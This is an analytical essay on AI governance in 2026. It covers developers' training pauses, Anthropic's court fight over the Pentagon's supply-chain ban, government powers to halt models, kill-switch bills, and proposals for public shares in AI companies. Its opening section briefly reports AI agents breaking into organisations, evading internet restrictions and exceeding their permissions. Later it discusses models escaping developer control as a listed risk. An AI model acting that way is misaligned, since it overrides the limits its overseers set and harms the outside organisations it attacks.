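| August | Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations |
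| September | OpenAI paused training and other work in which its most capable models use tools, and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | An agent had evaded internet restrictions, and the new model had exceeded its permissions in tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

Safety is a good explanation for the first three rows. The models had already done things nobody had authorised, and the companies mostly stopped the kinds of work that had gone wrong. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, so the staff who had defeated the board in 2023 acted as a check on management this time.

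Public pressure probably mattered too. Hugging Face had detected the break-in before OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. The companies also had a commercial reason to act, since few businesses would buy an agent that might break into someone else's network.

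Anthropic's decision to move the start of training from November to January is a better test because no scandal forced it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that the company postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another.

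Commercial interest can explain part of this. A company's model weights are among its most valuable property, so it has a business reason to protect them from theft. Delaying a training run also frees chips to serve paying customers. The announcement came eleven days after the share sale, when it could no longer lower the price Anthropic received. In September, Amodei had also called for the industry to slow down, and critics could have asked why his own company wasn't doing so.

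These motives don't explain the postponed releases well, because a model earns nothing from customers who can't use it. Amodei also noted that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so a six-week delay is a real sacrifice. The delay suggests that Mowshowitz was partly wrong to expect that Anthropic would not slow down alone. But a common rule might slow development much more. Six weeks would lengthen the 18-month race in Gan's model by about 8%, while the pace that was best for all three companies made it nearly four times as long.

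Anthropic also plans to try, on its own, a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help develop a more powerful one. Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days for such work. The difference gives a rough idea of how much caution he thinks competition rules out.

Because Amodei wanted the delay, none of this shows whether the Trust's trustees could impose one on a chief executive who didn't want it.

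### Asking the public

Both companies have also asked ordinary people how their models should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues, describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 Americans voted on possible rules for an AI system and could propose their own. The researchers turned the most popular rules into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. They then trained one model on this constitution and another on Anthropic's own.

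The two constitutions overlapped by about half. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The resulting model was about as good as the other at mathematics and language, and showed less social bias on a standard test. Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test ways of gathering public views. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people to judge its models' answers and used the results to revise its published rules for how the models should behave.

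The law professor Gilad Abiri argued in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) that such efforts do not make a company's rules democratically legitimate. Publishing a constitution lets people see the rules, and a survey lets them comment. But in Abiri's view, people who live under rules should be able to see themselves as their authors, through a political process that binds whoever applies the rules. In the Anthropic experiment, the company chose the question and was free to ignore the answer, and the researchers chose the participants. Abiri proposed that citizens write the constitution themselves and that public "AI courts" interpret it in difficult cases.

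No legislature asked Anthropic to write rules for millions of people. This answers the objection that nobody votes on aviation rules either. Officials write those rules after consulting airlines and passengers, but a legislature gave them that power and can take it away. A harder problem for Abiri is that the leading models have users in almost every country. A constitution written by Americans would give users elsewhere no more say than Ukrainians had over Starlink.

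In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, written by its own staff. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. This instruction might stop a rogue employee, but Anthropic can remove it by retraining the model.

### The case for acting before the law does

Anthropic argues that AI is advancing faster than the laws and social norms that restrain other dangerous industries, so a responsible company has to begin without them. It calls the Trust an experiment and has said it isn't ready to offer it as an example to others.

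The best evidence for this view is the history of Anthropic's scaling policy. Other leading developers wrote their own versions after 2023, and a California law now requires large developers to publish such a policy and follow it. Legislators might have taken much longer to design the requirement from scratch. But the law lets a developer change its policy as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons, so Anthropic could still have dropped its pause pledge.

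Waiting for a law would also have left the models of 2026 with fewer safeguards, and a company that stopped completely would have had less influence on the others. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He also wants regulators to have the power to block dangerous models, which would take the final decision away from companies like his. Without such a law, Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether its safeguards are good enough to resume training.

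## What governments could order AI developers to do in 2026

In February 2026 the US government banned Anthropic from federal work because the company would not drop two limits on military use, and in June it made Anthropic switch off its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. It based neither decision on a law written for AI. The European Union and a few American states had such laws by then, but these deal mostly with disclosure and sales, and hardly at all with training.

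### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the military always banned two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person's approval. The terms allowed some sensitive work, including offensive cyber operations.

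In the autumn of 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to the military and the other as essential.

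Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies that depended on it up to six months. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. The Treasury, the State Department and others began removing Claude within days. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The following morning, his under secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

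### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because Congress had assigned challenges under the two laws to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The 2010 law before her covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo written after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

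Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism, and the Fifth by acting without first giving the company a chance to respond.

A month later, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government. The 2018 law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted Anthropic's training as manipulation because the company trains Claude to refuse some tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

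Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should imply deception, as the words around it do. Otherwise, she argued, the government could designate any contractor whose lawful terms it disliked as a supply chain risk. National Law Review raises a similar concern about ordinary software. On the majority's reading, a supplier could be a supply chain risk because it can send out updates or cut off customers who don't pay.

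The black-box argument is also a weak reason to single out one company, because it applies equally to the models the Pentagon bought from other companies. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called AI "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing.

The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that the Pentagon kept buying from Anthropic through years of Amodei's public warnings and broke with it only when contract talks failed. Lin relied on what officials said at the time, such as Hegseth's complaint about "arrogance and betrayal". Both may be partly right. A contract dispute explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop an aircraft maker from using Claude for payroll.

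For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit in October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of wide importance. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

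### Should a supplier limit how an army uses its product?

The Pentagon's main argument was that elected leaders, acting within the law, should decide how the armed forces fight. Thayer (2026) made this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but thought a supplier of critical technology creates dangerous uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the department call them in real time whenever it needed an exception.

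The worry that a company could cut off technology a military relies on is reasonable after Musk's reported decision to cut off Starlink around Kherson. But that decision came as a surprise, whereas Anthropic stated its limits in advance. The government also didn't rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not see, change or switch off Claude once the military had installed it. Unlike Ukraine, the Pentagon also had alternatives. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from".

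Anthropic's case doesn't require that companies have a say in military policy. Lin agreed that the department could buy AI from anyone it liked, but she objected to penalties that went far beyond ending a contract. If the government can ruin a company for refusing its terms, a signed government contract is weak evidence that the company agreed freely. Anthropic told the full D.C. Circuit that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

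Amodei argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". If he is right, a promise to allow all lawful uses would include uses that Congress has not yet considered banning. That is a reason for Congress to pass a law on surveillance and autonomous weapons rather than leave the matter permanently to a contractor or a cabinet secretary.

### How democratic was the Pentagon's decision?

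Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". He had a point, because voters had chosen Trump, Congress had passed both supply-chain laws, and judges could review how officials applied them. This was clearly state control, and it had the main elements of democratic control.

Several of the checks failed, however. The 2010 law requires officials to consult, consider milder measures and explain their decision to Congress before they exclude a supplier. Hegseth announced his decision on social media first. His letters to congressional committees did not describe any milder measures, and the department later conceded that it had made procedural errors. Agencies that had no dispute with Anthropic obeyed Trump's post within hours.

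The courts acted, but slowly and somewhat reluctantly. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning that the ban posed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during an active military conflict. Lin's judgment came six months after the announcements. Anthropic could afford to wait, since its reported valuation had passed $900 billion by then. A start-up that lost its federal customers and every defence contractor on the same day would probably have signed.

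### Who could stop a model?

The table lists the main powers governments have over frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. "Used" gives the status as of early December 2026.

| Power | Legal basis | Holder | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market | EU AI Act, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | European Commission | No known case |
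| Require an export licence, which can force a model offline | Export control law | US Commerce Department | Yes, on two Anthropic models in June |
| Exclude a supplier from defence systems | Supply-chain law of 2018 | US Secretary of War | Yes, on Anthropic in March |
| Make a company supply the military | Defense Production Act, 1950 | US president | Threatened in February |
| Fine a developer for breaking disclosure rules | State laws on frontier AI | State officials | No known case |
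| Ask a developer to delay a release | None | US government | Reportedly, on GPT-5.6 |

**The European Union** has the clearest power to give AI developers orders. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, and order a company to restrict it or take it off the European market, but it can't stop a company from training a model outside the EU. The EU's courts can overturn the Commission's decisions, and the European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, so the EU's system comes closest to democratic control.

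The fines may not do much to deter a fast-growing company. They can reach 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of 2025 revenue is about $138 million, less than it took in per day in the third quarter of 2026. In 2027 the limit will be about $1.5 billion if its sales hold steady.

**American states** have less power over releases. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earns in eight minutes. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law left out this ban. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier developers.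 These laws help officials and the public find out about dangers, but the company still decides whether to release a model.

**The federal government** had no general AI safety law, but it still halted access to two models. Anthropic cut off both on 12 June because of export restrictions and restored them on 1 July, a day after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Export rules apply to foreigners, including those inside the United States, so a company that can't check every user's nationality may have to stop serving everyone, including Americans.

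The June suspension shows that a government can halt a commercial model quickly. It was harder to challenge than the Pentagon's ban because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the law companies ordinarily use to sue agencies for acting arbitrarily. Congress wrote the act to keep weapons technology from foreign rivals, not to decide whether a product is safe for the American public.

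Most of Washington's other influence depended on companies agreeing. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release if their developers let it. OpenAI reportedly delayed GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. It had no legal duty to comply, but it had seen another developer face consequences in February for refusing an official request.

In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei welcomed it but warned that even one company breaking its voluntary promises could be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

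### Control without ownership

Some researchers call this pattern *soft nationalisation*, in which governments control developers through contracts, export rules, security requirements and informal pressure instead of owning them. It resembles the gradual tightening that the Cairo Review predicted, and events in 2026 have so far supported that prediction.

A regulation sets rules in advance for every developer, whereas officials can use a contract demand, an export restriction or a telephone call to single out one company. This makes it easy for them to mix unrelated aims. A developer negotiating a military contract knows that the same government could take its next model offline, and it may give way for that reason even if nobody makes a threat.

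AI developers can also put pressure on the government. In April, while the Pentagon was defending its ban in court, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding security flaws. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. The government needed the model too much to treat Anthropic consistently as an enemy, and this dependence gave Anthropic the kind of structural power Lindblom described.

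Soft nationalisation has one advantage, which is speed. Congress had not passed a federal AI law by the time Anthropic's models could find thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. An official who believed in June that a model was dangerous could either use export controls or do very little.

### A test for the power to say no

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a way to check whether anyone really controls a frontier AI system. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time, and they want those people to answer for failing to do so. In their view, anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses such systems should state publicly:

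1. who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who answers for letting it go ahead;
2. who outside it checks the decision, and what they can do if they disagree;
3. what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

An answer counts only if it names the person who decides, gives the date the arrangement took effect, and includes a number outsiders can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also describe a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or state that no stop has been used or tested in this way.

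The White House Accord does badly on this test because its outside auditors cannot stop anything. The Commission does better because it has a legal power and a date, but it has not yet shown that it can get a major model withdrawn. On the third question, Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long they take to build a system and how long others need to check it. If a developer produces a stronger model every two months and evaluators need three months to check each one, the checks fall further behind with each release.

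Trump's February order would pass much of the test. Everyone knew who had decided and when, and agencies began to comply the same day. Lin nevertheless found it illegal. The definition holds people accountable for failing to stop something dangerous, but it applies less to someone who stops something for a bad reason. To measure democratic control, the test would also have to cover what law allows the stop and who can reverse it.

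For now, the paper proposes only that companies publish their answers, which each company can do without waiting for the others. It expects contracts and laws to follow, because a company can publish an embarrassing answer and still carry on as before.

### Proposals for a public veto

In June, Anthropic called for the government to have the legal power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described this as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Within four months, Congress had several similar proposals.

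A bipartisan House bill proposed in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that adds a duty of care, a legal requirement to take reasonable precautions against harm. The draft would also override state AI laws.

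Anthropic's own proposals changed over the year. In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company asked for a power to "block or deter" deployment, with fines that rise with a developer's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. In October it confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the procedure would work as follows:

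1. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, examine a developer and its models.
2. If they find an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they tell the department within 72 hours.
3. The department asks a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.
4. The judge decides. No other agency or official may suspend it.

The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, and threaten either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have qualified, unless officials could show that far worse was about to happen. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*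 criticised the draft for letting developers pay their own evaluators, although the payment could not depend on the result.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed much stronger rules. Developers would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests, and evaluators inside each company would have the same access as employees. He also included his 60-to-90-day wait before a new model helps to build a stronger one. Anthropic plans to try a shorter wait. Most importantly, the government could block training as well as release if a model's capabilities passed set limits and its safeguards had not improved to match.

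InfoCom reports that Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. The October draft would have overridden some state laws. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress, which may explain part of the change. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

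The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but would not let it block them. If CAISI missed a deadline, developers could release the model anyway. Suppose that five developers each release four major models a year, and that CAISI has one team, which needs six weeks per model. The team could finish only eight of the twenty evaluations in a year, and developers could release the other twelve models unevaluated. Congress could therefore make the law largely ineffective without repealing it, by cutting CAISI's budget.

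### Would a veto protect the leading companies?

Stigler warned that rules can shield large companies from newcomers, and his warning applies to rules that Anthropic helped design. A $20 million safety test would be a minor expense for a company with $60 billion of revenue but could bankrupt a start-up.

Much of this objection would not apply under the thresholds in Anthropic's June framework. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Switzerland's Apertus, trained with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, would fall below the computing threshold. A company that spends $1 billion on research can probably afford the tests.

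The objection is stronger against other parts of Amodei's plan. He wants tighter measures against *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. Distillation can help a foreign rival copy years of work, but it is also one of the cheapest ways for any newcomer to catch up. A compulsory wait also protects whoever is ahead. If a rival is two months behind and both companies must wait 60 days before using a new model in research, the leader can be careful without losing its lead, which is good for safety for the reasons in Gan's model.

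### Would it be safe to give a government this power?

After the Pentagon dispute, people might reasonably hesitate to let the same officials block AI models. According to Truthout, Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A president with a veto over models could use it against a company that criticised him or one whose models gave answers he disliked. He could also choose not to block a dangerous model because it belonged to a friend.

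The United States government already has a rough version of the power to suspend AI models. In June it took two models offline without having to show a judge that they threatened anyone's life. Anthropic's October draft would require such proof and would let only the Commerce Department seek a suspension. A narrow new power could therefore leave a president with less freedom than he has now, if the law also limits the existing powers. Commerce runs most export controls, so Congress would have to explicitly bar it from using them to suspend models.

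A law's wording would matter a great deal, because the D.C. Circuit read the words "otherwise manipulate" broadly enough to allow an entire ban. The law could define the risks narrowly and require written reasons. It could also let officials act first in an emergency, but make their order lapse after perhaps two weeks unless a judge renewed it. Judges may still defer to the government when it cites national security, as they did in April. Giving the decision to an independent commission would help only if the president couldn't dismiss its members at will, and the Supreme Court has been making such dismissals easier.

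A high threshold gives companies more protection from politicians but leaves the public less protected from companies. Critics of Anthropic's draft mostly worry about the risk to the public, while Anthropic, after its year with the Pentagon, has reason to worry about politicians.

### Leaving it to private regulators

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan in 2025, has argued for *private governance*, which tries to avoid giving officials a veto. The government would license private bodies to set safety standards, and developers could choose a body and submit to its inspections. In return, they would gain protection from some lawsuits over harm their users cause. If a body became too lenient, the government could revoke its licence, and its developers would lose their protection.

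Private bodies could pay enough to hire good engineers and could change their standards in weeks. No politician could order them to block a particular company. Since several bodies would compete, a mistake by one would not delay the whole industry.

However, these bodies would also compete for business from the companies they inspect. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. The government could punish such a body afterwards, but by then a dangerous model might already have done harm. The protection from lawsuits would also weaken the one check that outsiders can start themselves, so Amodei's decision to keep liability in place matters.

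Private inspectors work better under a public authority than in place of one. Aircraft makers' own engineers do much of the US aviation regulator's certification work. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators found that the regulator had left too much to Boeing. But it could still ground every 737 MAX in the country, and did, though only after most other countries had.

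## Public shares in AI companies

A regulator can stop a company from doing something, but it doesn't give the public any of the company's profits. The Trump administration, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI have all suggested that the public should own part of the AI industry. A share can bring its owner income, votes at shareholder meetings, or a veto over particular decisions, and a government can have any of these without the others.

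| | Income | Votes | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel stake, since August 2025 | About 10% of any dividends, plus gains if the shares rise | About 10%, almost always for the board's proposals | None, but selling control of its factories would cost Intel dearly |
| U.S. Steel golden share, since June 2025 | None | Appoints one director | Plant closures, moving jobs abroad, name and headquarters |
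| OpenAI's idea, reported July 2026 | 5% of each leading developer | At most a small minority | None reported |
| Sanders's bill, June 2026 | 50% of each large AI company | 50%, plus board seats | Anything that needs a majority of shareholders' votes |

### Intel and U.S. Steel

The American chip maker Intel was due to receive federal grants under the CHIPS Act of 2022. In August 2025 the Trump administration made it issue shares in return for $8.9 billion of that money. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), its report to investors on the deal, the government could receive up to 433 million shares. Intel issued 275 million of them when the deal closed and set aside the rest until the remaining money arrived (Intel, 2025).

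As an Intel shareholder, the government has to vote for the board's candidates and proposals, except where a vote would break the agreement or damage Intel's relationship with the government. The government has no board seat and no right to inside information, according to an Intel press release. The stake therefore gives the public little say and mostly protects Intel's managers, since about 10% of the vote is already committed against any shareholder who opposes them.

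The government can also buy another 240 million shares at $20 each if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories within five years. In April 2026 the original stake was worth $36 billion, or about $83 a share, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. At that share price, the extra shares would have been worth about $15 billion more than the government had to pay for them, so few boards would sell the factories even though Intel legally can.

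Intel seems to have had little choice about the deal. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, describes papers prepared for Intel's board that came out in a shareholder lawsuit. According to the papers, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and the finance chief also heard that "rejection will have consequences". The full notes of the meeting are still secret, at Intel's request. Congress had voted for grants, not a share purchase, and Intel warned investors that a court or a later Congress might find the deal unauthorised.

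U.S. Steel is the opposite, because the government has strong vetoes but no claim on the profits. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, it accepted a golden share. Under that share, U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to close factories, move production or jobs abroad, change its name or leave Pittsburgh, Fortune (2025) reported. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) wrote that he held the share himself and appointed a Commerce Department lawyer as a director. After Trump leaves office, the Treasury and Commerce departments take over the consent rights, according to S&P Global.

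The veto works even as a threat. In September 2025 U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had warned the company that Trump would use the golden share. But no law lists the reasons for which a president may use the veto.

### OpenAI's 5%

OpenAI has suggested that leading AI developers each donate 5% of their shares to a new public fund. Tom's Hardware found no indication that Google, Meta or Anthropic would take part. OpenAI first approached the White House about the idea more than a year before it became news, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). The government's request that OpenAI delay GPT-5.6 came only days before the news, so it can't have prompted the idea.

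A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion at the company's valuation of $852 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn*, 2026). If the government sold the shares, it could make a single payment of about $125 to each of 340 million Americans. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value each year, each person would get about $6 a year. At November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, the one-off payment would be $184.

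The stake would also give the public little influence, because the OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors. A stake might make the government more lenient toward OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that officials would have a financial interest when they decided whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model.

### Half of every large AI company

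Sanders wants ten times as much. He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) on 18 June. A *sovereign wealth fund* is a state-owned investment fund.

The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, computing equipment, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much in little more than a day, so the bill would reach far beyond the leading developers. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from the AI business, and the tax would then apply only to the latter.

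Companies would pay in new shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue another 100 to the fund. The existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. A company that underpaid would owe enough extra shares to raise the fund's stake to 60%.

Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would appoint them with the Senate's consent and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They would serve five years, could not own AI shares, and could not work for an AI company for five years afterwards. Under the text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the president would choose them from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and the House speaker. Bernie Sanders's Senate office calls these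 "bipartisan names", but a party that led both chambers could write all the lists. Even then, at most four commissioners could belong to the same party.

The commission would use the fund's votes to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency. It would also put as many directors on each company's board as its shares allowed. These directors could put the commission's goals ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

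With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one. Its half would still end most founders' control, because the fund would receive shares of every class, including those with extra votes. Musk, for example, has 82% of the votes at SpaceX, but would have 41% in a separated AI business with the same owners.

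Shareholders rarely vote on whether to train or release a model, so the board seats would probably matter more than the votes. Directors can see internal plans and test results that a regulator might learn about only after an accident.

### Where the money would come from

Sanders's office expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion. An annual payout of 5% would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each American. At their June valuations, half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic were together worth about $0.9 trillion, so most of the $7 trillion must come from chip makers and from the AI businesses inside companies such as Google and Amazon. Those AI businesses don't yet have a market price of their own.

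| Scheme | Value of the public's shares | Payment per person | Payment if valuations halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, sold | $42.6bn | $125 once | $63 once |
| 5% of every company in Sanders's fund, kept | $700bn | $103 a year | $51 a year |
| Sanders's fund | $7tn | $1,030 a year | $515 a year |

The bill bases each payment on the fund's average value over the year. If valuations halved in the middle of a year, the payment would fall to about $770 that year and $515 the next.

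The payout also depends on cash that the companies may not have. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends. He admitted that many AI companies are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in total dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta already invest nearly all their cash, so the first payments would probably be much smaller than $1,030 unless the companies built far fewer data centres.

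The tax would apply again whenever a company issued new shares, although Sanders calls it "one-time". Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre. It has to give the fund an equal number of new shares for free. If the data centre is worth what it cost, the company is now worth $110 billion and the fund's half is worth $55 billion. The new investors want shares worth the $10 billion they paid, which leaves the original private owners with $45 billion, down from $50 billion. The original owners break even only if the data centre is worth $20 billion, twice its cost.

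This would slow the building of AI systems, which some of Sanders's supporters would welcome. But it would also push companies to borrow instead of issuing shares, and Jensen and Meckling's argument about limited liability suggests that owners of heavily indebted companies have more reason to gamble.

### When the referee owns a team

The federal government had stakes in 41 companies in late 2026, according to a count by the libertarian Cato Institute that CBS News reported in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The government also bought shares in hundreds of banks during the 2008 crisis, but Congress had authorised those purchases. Cato's Tad DeHaven told CBS that the recent purchases were "completely improvised" and made without legislation. He compared the government to a referee with a stake in the teams.

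In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, DeHaven notes that the government buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. If it also owns shares in them, it gains when it treats them gently or gives them contracts that their competitors deserved. The $27 billion paper gain on Intel shares by April 2026 is therefore ambiguous evidence. According to Intel's board papers, the administration could help "with customers", so some of the gain may reflect expected favours.

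Nvidia would be a harder case than Intel. The government decides which of its chips may go to China, and as a shareholder it would profit from approving more sales. Trump said on 23 November that he would have "loved" to take a stake but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. A week later, Semafor reported that he had raised the idea privately, and White House officials said to take his comments seriously. Nvidia has no comparable grants for the government to convert into shares, so it is unclear how he would do it. Trump himself owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares. The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments and denies any conflict.

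A public fund would give voters a similar conflict. If a safety rule cut the value of Sanders's fund by 10%, everyone's yearly payment would fall by $103, and AI companies would remind people of this. It may be healthy for voters to feel both the costs and the benefits of caution, as society as a whole does in Jones's model. But people would see the smaller payment every year and might never know which accidents the rule had prevented.

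The state would also have more reason to rescue a failing company. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns of an incentive to make sure the companies never fail. Sanders's bill bars using the fund's money for bailouts, but a future Congress could use other money. Sanders told the Associated Press, "We're not going to lose any money, even if there is a bust." He is right in the sense that the shares would cost taxpayers nothing, but households that had come to rely on a yearly payment would press Congress to protect it.

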